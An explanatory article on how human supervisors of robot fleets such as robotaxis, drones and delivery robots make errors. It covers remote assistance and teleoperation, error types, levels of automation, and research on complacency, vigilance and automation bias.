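# Operator error and automation complacency in supervised robot fleets, and the effect of interface design

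## What does a human supervisor of a robot fleet do?

A supervised robot fleet is a group of machines that work largely on their own while a smaller number of people watch them, answer their requests or take control when they cannot continue. Robotaxis, delivery robots, drones, warehouse robots and driverless mine trucks run this way. A fleet supervisor, or operator, is responsible for several such machines at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis.

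Engineers call the job supervisory control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, adopts an existing division of the job into five roles, performed in a repeating cycle: the person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. In a working fleet, different people often hold these roles, and software does much of the planning. The operator still monitors and intervenes, and most operator errors arise in those two roles.

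### Four kinds of work

Continuous monitoring means watching machines that have not requested help. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) assigns this work to a "fleet manager", who tracks the positions, error messages and delays of all the vehicles and calls in a colleague when one behaves oddly.

Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person sends to a vehicle while it continues to drive itself. For example, specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can send a truck information about an unusual road closure but cannot steer or brake it, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven company letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts.

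In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a remote operator controls the vehicle's steering, speed and braking directly. In its letter to the senator, Tesla describes this as a last resort for its robotaxis. An operator may take over only when the car is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. This allows the operator, for instance, to move the car out of an awkward position without waiting for a field worker.

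Some faults need a person at the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who climbed into a Waymo car and, while in contact with the company, switched off the self-driving system and drove the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode took less than three minutes.

The line between remote assistance and remote driving is not firm. Waymo says that it does not use remote drivers, yet its letter mentions a tool with which an agent could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects more broadly to the word "assistance" in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. Remote assistants may have to judge what a traffic signal shows, whether a shape is a person or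 a trick of the light, or whether a car can safely move after a crash. Koopman's test is whether the person's decision can hurt someone, with or without a steering wheel. The objection is sound as far as error is concerned, because a wrong answer can do harm whoever is formally driving.

### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a robotaxi approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The driving software cannot determine which lane they close, so it sends a request. Some companies have the vehicle stop first. Motional's letter, for example, describes a robotaxi that stops safely and then sends its request with a proposed plan.

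At Waymo the request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and can rewind the recording. The video is slightly delayed, and Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Motional told Senator Edward J. Markey's staff that data took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the agent and 80 to travel back, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

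At the cones, the agent then answers by naming the closed lane. In harder cases the agent proposes a path, and at Motional the agent may simply approve the plan the car has sent.

Last, the software compares the answer with what the sensors now detect, then follows it, waits, or rejects it. Waymo's letter describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If nothing works, the car stays where it is and a field worker comes to fetch it.

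This final check protects against some wrong answers better than others. Sensors can detect a cyclist in the proposed path, but they help much less when the answer is about what a scene means, since the vehicle asked because it was unsure of that. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

### Names for the errors

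Errors can occur at every step of this cycle and in the monitoring outside it. For each term, the table gives an invented example and the point where the error usually occurs.

| Term | Meaning | Example in a fleet | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | A problem without an alert or a response | A delivery robot's wheel jams and no alert reaches the control centre | Detection, or the operator's reaction to an alert |
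| False alarm | An alert without a problem | A drone reports an obstacle that turns out to be a shadow | Detection |
| Automation complacency | Checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, so that some failures go unnoticed | After a quiet month an operator looks at each drone's camera hourly instead of every ten minutes, and overlooks one that has drifted | Monitoring |
| Omission error | Failing to act on a problem because the automation did not report it | A mine truck stands stuck on the haul road; its status light stays green and the dispatcher does nothing | Monitoring |
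| Lost situation awareness | No longer knowing what is happening around a machine, what it means or what is likely to happen next | An operator returns to a robotaxi after helping another and does not realise that the lane beside it has reopened | Viewing the scene |
| Over-trust | Trust that exceeds the system's reliability in the situation | An operator who has seen a car's plans succeed in daylight relies on them equally in heavy rain at night | Viewing and deciding |
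| Automation bias | Giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence justifies | The display marks a lane as clear, and the operator discounts a blurred figure in the camera picture | Deciding |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong machine recommendation although contrary evidence was available | The operator approves a path through a lane where the camera shows a worker | Deciding |
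| Mistake | An action that goes as intended but rests on a wrong judgement | The operator misreads the cones and reports the wrong lane as closed | Deciding |
| Slip | An action that differs from what the person intended | The operator means to stop robot 14 and stops robot 41 | Entering the command |
| Mode error | An action that would be right in one state of the system but is wrong in its present state | The operator presses "forward" to suggest a move, but the vehicle is under direct control and sets off at once | Entering the command |

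Complacency, bias and over-trust describe how a person checks, weighs or believes information, while omission and commission errors are events that an observer can count. Either can occur without the other. An operator who has stopped checking makes no visible error as long as the machine keeps working, and a careful operator can still approve a bad plan because the camera picture was poor.

The kind of work also limits which errors a supervisor can make. Waymo's agents do not watch cars that have sent no request, so they have few chances to make the kind of omission error shown in the table. But when the software fails to detect that it needs help, it sends no request, and no agent is watching the car. A fleet manager who monitors every machine might catch such a failure, but only by continuing to watch machines that almost never need attention.

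Remote work also makes situation awareness harder to build. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that a remote operator's awareness differs from a driver's in ways that existing accounts of automated driving leave out. A driver has been watching the road for the last few minutes, while a remote operator who answers a request joins partway through. Some researchers cited by Wolf and colleagues conclude that one person cannot support a single vehicle while overseeing a whole fleet, because building the necessary awareness takes too much attention.

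### Levels of automation, approval and veto

The level of automation is how much of sensing, deciding and acting the machine does without the person. Chen and colleagues reproduce a widely used scale from 2000 that has ten levels for decisions and actions. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first and informs the person less at each level, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

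Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody responds, though the screen may be nearly identical, with one proposal and one button. At level 5, the robot waits. Mutzenich and colleagues mention a shuttle in Bryan, Texas, that stopped for pedestrians and objects and then stood still until a person in a call centre was free to authorise a restart. At level 6, a delivery robot might cross a street in ten seconds unless its operator objects. If the operator spends those ten seconds on another robot, the delivery robot crosses without anyone having reviewed the decision.

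If the operator is not paying attention, a robot that needs approval waits, while a robot that acts unless vetoed goes ahead unchecked. But requiring approval means the operator must respond to every proposal, including the great majority that are fine, and a person who presses "approve" hundreds of times a day may stop reading the proposals. A veto system spares the operator those presses but relies on them to notice a bad proposal in time.

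Working fleets do not always fit the scale. At Motional, a person must approve a plan, but the software can still decline to carry it out. At Waymo, the car keeps driving and making decisions while it waits for an answer to its request, and the company states in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. In those cases the agent neither approved the decision nor had a real chance to veto it.

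The level can also change during a trip. A separate scale from the engineering body SAE International classes road vehicles from 0 to 5 by who does the driving. At Level 2 a human driver is in charge with some assistance, and at Level 4 the vehicle drives itself within set limits. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car could be classed as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it seeks help, and as Level 4 again afterwards. Waymo says its software remains in control throughout. Either way, an operator who moves between vehicles has to know how much each one will do unaided at that moment, and mode errors begin when that knowledge is out of date.

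### What an error rate requires

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. Calculating it requires some way to know the right answer in each case.

Comparing how often operators' wrong answers lead to incidents in different fleets requires knowing how many requests the operators answered. In a hypothetical month, wrong answers lead to 4 incidents in robotaxi fleet A and 12 in fleet B. If A's operators answered 2,000 requests and B's answered 24,000, A had one such incident per 500 answers and B had one per 2,000. B's rate is therefore a quarter of A's, even though B had three times as many incidents.

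Nor do they reveal how often the operators were wrong, since most wrong answers may do no harm. Suppose that reviewers draw 500 of fleet B's answers at random and find 5 errors. That is 1 percent, or about 240 wrong answers in the month, of which only 12 led to an incident. (With so small a sample the true number could plausibly lie anywhere between about 80 and 550.)

An error rate should count only the opportunities to make that type of error. If a vehicle sends 1,000 proposals, 20 of them are wrong, and the operator approves 10 of those 20, then bad approvals make up 1 percent of all proposals. But the commission error rate is 50 percent, because the operator can make this error only when a proposal is wrong. In a 2008 laboratory study of a simulated control task, described by Chen and colleagues, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. That figure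 is a share of participants, so it does not imply that half of all diagnoses misled someone.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven road-fleet companies declined to disclose how often their operators intervene, so the public lacks the denominator needed to calculate an error rate. Waymo says the raw number of requests reveals little about its driving system because so many lapse unanswered. That is a fair objection to using all requests as the denominator, but counting only answered requests would avoid the problem. Motional reports no crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a causal or contributory role, but does not give the total number of remote interactions. It also reports that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 percent of these interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. Without the totals, these percentages cannot show whether operators now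 handle fewer requests.

Some published figures do include a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. In 2019 Waymo recorded 110 disengagements, or handovers from the driving system to a trained human, in 1.45 million miles in California, which Mutzenich and colleagues calculate as one per 13,182 miles. This rate measures how often control passed from the automation to a person, but not whether the person then did the right thing.

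The companies may hold much of the missing data on operator error. Waymo says in its letter that it measures agents on correctness and handling time, and Tesla describes in its own letter random audits in which experienced staff decide whether an operator took the right action. But the requests that reach a person are often ambiguous, and two competent reviewers may disagree about them. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing the scenario and its correct answer in advance, which is one reason most usable error rates come from simulations.

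## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

The standard account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates robot fleets. It is mainly about process plants, where a few people in a control room oversee machinery that mostly regulates itself. Bainbridge argued from earlier studies of control-room work and ran no experiment herself, but later experimenters have tested parts of her argument.

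### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who considers the human operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not figure out how to automate, which may not suit a person or form a sensible job. As the automation improves, the operator steps in less often, and the easy cases tend to disappear first. The falling share of unusual static obstacles in Motional's letter to Senator Markey is slight evidence of this.

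Meanwhile the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge points to studies in which experienced plant operators brought a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshot and corrected repeatedly. Physical skills, especially timing, fade with disuse, so a former expert who now only watches may handle the controls like a novice. That operator also struggles to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average and a lighter workload.

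Knowledge of how the process behaves fades in the same way. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire. A drone supervisor who has never flown by hand has none of the relevant skill, whereas a robotaxi agent who drives to work keeps some of it.

An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has to decide with very little information, and a remote agent who opens a request from a stopped vehicle is in much the same position.

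Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect faults, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For instance, a delivery robot with a dragging wheel may steer against the drag, so its track on the map looks normal until it can no longer compensate.

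Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Part of this argument applies less to fleets. An operator who handles requests from 40 vehicles practises the common ones every day, even if each vehicle seldom needs help, so operators mainly lose skill at unusual jobs such as driving a vehicle by hand. Many ground robots can also stop, and Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap. A drone cannot always shut down, because it has to stay in the air while somebody works out what is wrong.

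*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a more recent review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, also lists skill decay among the long-term effects of automation. It notes that most of this research concerns hands-on control, often in emergencies, and may not transfer directly to office work. Remote assistance lies somewhere between the two. An agent who identifies a closed lane on a screen has little manual skill to lose, but can still lose the knowledge needed to judge an unfamiliar scene.

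### The 1993 experiment

Bainbridge had asserted that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this in the laboratory. Across two experiments, 40 people ran a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a drifting marker on target with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady. An automated routine watched the engine gauges for malfunctions and corrected them. Sometimes the routine missed one, and the participant had to notice it and respond.

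The experimenters varied how often the routine missed malfunctions. For some participants, its reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions) or low (9 of every 16). For others, it alternated between these levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, the participants whose routine had constant reliability were doing much worse. On average, they detected about 33 percent of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with about 82 percent for the other participants.

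The experimenters then removed the tracking and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, participants detected the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automated routine's reliability was constant or variable. This shows that people could see the malfunctions and could keep watching for the length of a session. They missed them when they had other tasks to do and the routine's reliability stayed constant.

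Some participants in the constant-reliability condition had a routine that consistently missed 7 of 16 malfunctions, and they also monitored it poorly, so trust in an excellent machine cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people keep noticing that a routine can fail when its reliability changes every ten minutes, but the experiment does not settle this.

The automated routine also failed far more often than any working fleet does. Even at the high-reliability setting, it missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. Participants had plenty of evidence that it needed checking, but most of those whose routine had constant reliability still missed most of its failures.

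### Very reliable systems

Failures in a well-run fleet are much rarer than that. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, report two laboratory studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers raised reliability to levels they considered realistic, and also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. This higher reliability severely impaired monitoring. Performance fell further as participants gained experience, and was worse when monitoring demanded more thought.

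Trust rose with reliability while monitoring declined. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, the dissertation behind the paper, also reports that participants who trusted automation more, had more confidence in it, and used it more often by their own account monitored worse overall. This correlation could mean that trust makes people monitor less, or that people who notice fewer failures come to trust the automation more because it seems to them to fail rarely.

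Experience may mislead operators about how often a robot fails. Suppose a robot's plans are wrong once in 1,000 cases, independently of one another. The chance that an operator handles 1,000 cases without encountering a wrong plan is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. In a control room of 100 people who have each handled 1,000 cases, about 37 would therefore have encountered no wrong plans. From their own experience, they could not tell a robot that fails once in 1,000 cases from one that fails once in 10,000. Some of the others would have encountered a wrong plan without noticing it, and would be left with the same impression.

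### Long watches and rare targets

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from wartime and post-war research on watch-keeping. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had participants watch a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and just over 25 percent in each half-hour after that.

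This is a real decline, but it falls well short of the impossibility Bainbridge described, since Mackworth's watchers still caught more than 70 percent of the signals at the end of two hours. Mackworth's participants got worse over time at a single job, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues' participants in 1993 did well with one job and badly with three. A fleet manager who watches screens where little happens faces the problem Mackworth studied. An agent who answers one robot's request while another drives unwatched is closer to the 1993 experiment. Many supervisors probably face both problems in a single shift.

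People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people in a laboratory to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. The searchers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. They looked at every picture, so neglect of the display cannot explain the misses. They tended to give up too soon on pictures that seemed empty, a habit that is easy to form after dozens of empty ones.

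This suggests that a fleet operator can open every camera view on schedule and still overlook a robot in trouble. A log of opened views would show only that the operator had followed the schedule.

### Complacency as a shift of attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and explains complacency mainly as a result of manual tasks competing with the automated task for the operator's attention. A neglected manual task goes wrong visibly and at once, while the automated task usually goes right anyway. The operator therefore shifts attention towards the manual work, and the habit strengthens because nothing bad follows. It continues until the operator notices a failure.

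This account explains the single-task result in the 1993 experiment, since participants had no other task to draw their attention away. It also avoids the suggestion of laziness in the word "complacency", because a supervisor may be working as hard as they can on robot 6 while neglecting robot 11.

The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This fits the attention account, because people who practise with automation that works are also practising the pattern of looking that will later make them miss a failure, and may become more fluent at it. The review also links complacency to automation bias, arguing that the two depend on overlapping attentional processes.

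People nevertheless differ in how complacent they become. In a laboratory study described by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, Prinzel and colleagues (2001) had 40 undergraduates monitor an automated system while managing fuel and tracking by hand. They divided participants into high- and low-complacency groups using a questionnaire on attitudes to automation. The high-complacency group did worse at both monitoring and tracking. A pure shift of attention to the manual task does not easily explain this, because it should have improved their tracking. Questionnaire scores also correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses of attention and memory (0.71), so the questionnaire may partly measure how easily a person's mind wanders, whatever the machine is doing.

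### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. One problem is the definition. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots in a flight simulation, define automation-induced complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. By that definition, every missed malfunction counts as complacency, even if the person was watching closely.

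Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected to inferring complacency from a missed failure. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. They point out that a person with several displays cannot look at all of them at once. Each display has an optimal checking rate, which depends on how fast the display changes and how serious a miss would be. Even a person who checks every display at its optimal rate will miss some signals. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if the person checked that display less often than was optimal.

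An operator who checks 20 drones by looking at each camera for 5 seconds in strict rotation takes 100 seconds to complete a round. A fault that can begin at any moment and is visible for 30 seconds has a 65 percent chance of coming and going between looks at that drone's camera. If every drone is equally likely to fail and the operator has no better method, nobody could have done better, yet an investigator who sees only the missed fault may well blame complacency.

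*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) tried to supply the missing standard. Its model scores each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation, so that researchers can compare what participants did with the best they could have done. In data from an earlier experiment, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor performance. Growing confidence in the automation should have made monitoring less efficient. This is a good objection for that experiment, but it reveals little about an operator who has watched reliable robots for six months, because no laboratory session reproduces that experience.

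Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that investigators use the label "complacency" in place of an explanation. An investigator sees that an operator missed a failure, infers that the operator was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. This circular reasoning doesn't explain what the operator was attending to or why that seemed sensible at the time, and no observation could prove it wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on Dekker's website, argues more broadly that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it. Applied to checking, this means that the same flexibility that lets operators skip a pointless check also lets them drop the routine when something strange happens.

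In *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the charge that nothing could refute these three concepts or complacency, which they treated together with trust. They argued that the concepts came from a large body of experiments, that researchers can measure each one separately from the error it is supposed to explain, and that each leads to different predictions and remedies. The charge does not hold, because a concept that makes predictions can be refuted if they fail.

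Eye-tracking can provide such a measurement. In *Automation in future air traffic management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman had professional controllers use an automated aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. In one simulated case, the aid failed to warn of a conflict. Controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less than they did when working without the aid. This avoids the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel described, because the researchers measured where controllers looked separately from whether they missed the conflict.

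It does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki, though. A good aid should perhaps let people look less often than they would without automation. Vu and colleagues similarly argue that when a system reliably reports critical situations, people can get on with other tasks without following every detail. An operator can also err by checking too much. In a laboratory experiment that Vu and colleagues cite, people intervened more often than required, apparently because working with a far more capable machine made them feel that they contributed too little.

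Experiments can measure complacency by tracking how operators divide their attention. An incident report that records only the missed failure is not enough to establish complacency. That would also require a record of where the operator looked and an estimate of how much looking was worthwhile.

### What a check costs

Suppose a robot's plan is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and a check takes the operator 10 seconds and always finds the error. Checking all 1,000 plans takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes, and catches one error. Checking is worthwhile only if the lost time, damage and harm from missing that error would outweigh the time spent checking.

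More generally, a check is worth making when

check cost < probability of a failure × probability that the check finds it × cost of a miss.

If tired operators find only 70 percent of the errors they check for, a missed error must waste more than about 14,300 seconds before checking saves time. If the software improves so that only one plan in 10,000 is wrong, the threshold with perfect checks rises to 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. An operator can therefore reasonably check less as a machine gets better, at least where a miss means a late parcel. If a miss could kill a pedestrian, the 10-second check is worthwhile at either failure rate.

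The 10 seconds an operator spends checking robot 6 may also keep robots 7 and 8 waiting. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

Failures are seldom spread evenly, so checking only the riskier cases can be much better than checking everything or nothing. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is wrong overall, but one in 100 is wrong in heavy rain, which accounts for 5 percent of cases. Half of all wrong plans then occur in heavy rain, so an operator who checks only those cases finds half the errors with 50 checks per 1,000 cases instead of 1,000. But this works only if the operator has been told that rain matters or has seen enough failures to notice. With one failure in 1,000 cases, learning this from experience could take years.

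Checking the automation can be worthwhile for the company but not for the operator. Suppose a wrecked delivery robot costs the company as much as 20 hours of an operator's paid time. If one case in 1,000 fails, a 10-second check saves the company an average of 72 seconds of paid time, about seven times what it spends on the check. The operator doesn't pay for the robot, and a missed failure might mean an unpleasant hour with a manager, if someone traces it back to them. But each check takes immediate effort and slows the operator down. Where a company measures agents on handling time as well as correctness, as Waymo does, a 10-second check takes up a sixth of a 60-second answer. This delay affects every answer, though the check almost never has a visible benefit.

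An operator who fears dismissal or prosecution may have more at stake than the company does, and may check far more than is worthwhile or stop robots at the slightest doubt. Both may also give too little weight to harm to a passer-by, unless the law makes one of them liable for it. Whether an operator checks "less than the failures warrant" therefore depends on whose losses are counted. An operator whose employer calls them complacent may have responded sensibly to the targets that the employer set.

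### Where robot operators look

Most of these experiments used gauges and simulated aircraft. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) used an eye tracker to record where twelve novices looked while watching robots. Each novice watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots working at the same time, either in a kitchen, in a living room, or in a hallway where they were searching for a missing person. The screen showed six camera views, three for each robot. Afterwards, the participants explained some of their shifts of gaze.

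For each type of robot activity, the researchers divided its share of the shifts of gaze from one robot to the other by its share of the viewing time. A score above 1 means that the activity drew more looks than its duration would predict. Precise arm movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. Participants who watched the same scenario agreed fairly well on which actions drew their gaze (0.54 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but agreement across all twelve participants was much weaker, at 0.24.

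The low score for idle robots should worry fleet designers, because a robot that needs help has often stopped moving. One participant reported getting bored while a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something new. If working operators behave the same way, their attention will tend to drift from a stuck robot to a busy one nearby that doesn't need help.

The evidence for this is still thin. The participants were not professional operators, and eight minutes is far too short to show the decline that Mackworth measured. To keep participants engaged, the researchers told them to talk to the robots, which probably changed where participants looked. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone detected a failure or define where a good operator should have looked. Their data therefore show what drew and lost participants' attention, but not whether anyone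 was complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense.

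## Why do people accept a machine's wrong recommendation?

Operators also make errors while looking straight at a machine's output. Suppose a robotaxi stops at a row of cones and proposes a path through the left lane. Without the proposal, the operator would have to scan the camera views, work out which lanes are open and compare the possible paths. The proposal reduces this work to judging whether one path looks acceptable. People who start from a suggested answer also tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring, and an operator who is looking for faults in the left lane may never consider the right lane. The operator also has some reason to trust the proposal, since the car has sensors and maps that the operator lacks.

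Linda Skitka, a psychologist who ran several of the main experiments on automation bias, gave similar explanations in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). She said that people take mental shortcuts, make less effort when they share a task (even with a computer), and defer to a machine they believe is smarter than they are. The article adds that pilots who have not followed events closely may doubt themselves and assume they are the ones missing something. Remote agents seem likely to do the same, because they join the scene partway through.

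### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of a computer aid in a laboratory study of 80 students, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the same experiment in more detail. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, the student had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half of the students had the aid, which announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

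Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 percent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges or map contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. The unaided group received no instructions, so there is no comparison for this second type of error.

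The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses across the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer across the other 12. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it were wrong on more than about one event in five. This estimate treats all errors as equally serious, which is rarely true in a fleet.

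Professional pilots make the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes a flight-simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had been reminded that five other indicators of fire were available.

### Unseen or discounted evidence

A person who follows a machine's wrong recommendation may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and believed the machine anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an article on the ethics of the problem, calls the first case weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. A clearer camera picture helps only operators who would otherwise not have looked.

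Skitka used written scenarios to try to find out whether people follow a computer because they prefer it to the gauges or because they don't check the gauges. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with a damaged engine. The computer indicated that the damage was in engine 1, and the gauges indicated engine 2. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was. They made 18 such choices, with different reliabilities and risks. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Participants showed no general preference for the computer when both sources were in front of them, so Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges.

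This is reasonable evidence against a built-in preference for computers. But the students had no joystick to manage and could read each source's reliability on the page, so the result does not rule out strong bias in a working control room. In a later laboratory study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed wrong compliance both to overlooking contrary information and to believing that the aid had better judgement.

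In the car and nuclear scenarios, the students also preferred whichever source recommended doing something. In the nuclear scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Skitka interpreted this as a bias towards action. However, the action was always to stop the car or shut down the reactor, so the students may have preferred caution. The scenarios therefore cannot show whether operators would lean towards approving or refusing a delivery robot's proposal to cross a road, since a bias towards action would favour approval and a preference for caution would favour refusal.

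### Accountability and a second person

In the 2000 accountability study, students made fewer errors of both kinds when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported the same link for students and pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996).

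The link does not show that feeling accountable causes better checking, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. Professional pilots may also feel accountable before an experimenter says anything, in which case the instruction could have little effect. The same may be true of fleet operators whose employers already audit their answers.

Adding a second person did not help either. In another laboratory study in Skitka's report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on the same kind of simulated flight. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of 6 wrong instructions. In the published account (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs were as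 likely as people working alone to make each kind of error.

If two people checked independently and each accepted a wrong instruction 54 percent of the time, both would accept it only 29 percent of the time. The pairs' actual rate was nowhere near that low. But the two people in each pair were hardly independent, because they sat together, saw the same prompts and could each leave the checking to the other. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a second agent answered the same request without seeing the first agent's answer.

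The researchers also tried telling students that they must verify each instruction and adding the word "Verify" to the display, but neither made a significant difference. Explaining the two types of error and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 on average, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This result is compatible with that conclusion, because students who received the explanation still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

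### Why wrong advice does more harm than wrong information

An aid can describe a situation or recommend what to do about it. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared the two in a laboratory study of 18 people, *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007). Participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to engage it (described in Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, 2007).

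One form of the aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. The other three gave recommendations: a ranked list of every pairing, the top three, or only the best one. The aid was correct 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

When the aid was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than information did and made decisions faster. Recommending only the single best choice helped most. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of recommendation but not with the information list. This difference was clearest at 80 percent reliability, while at 60 percent wrong information also reduced accuracy. An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) also found that wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information.

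Parasuraman and colleagues' explanation is that participants with the list still had to weigh the options and kept the underlying facts in view, whereas participants with a recommendation could stop looking for alternatives. Part of the difference may come from the errors themselves rather than from psychology, because a wrong distance in a list changes the decision only if it makes the wrong pairing look best, while a wrong recommendation always gives the wrong pairing.

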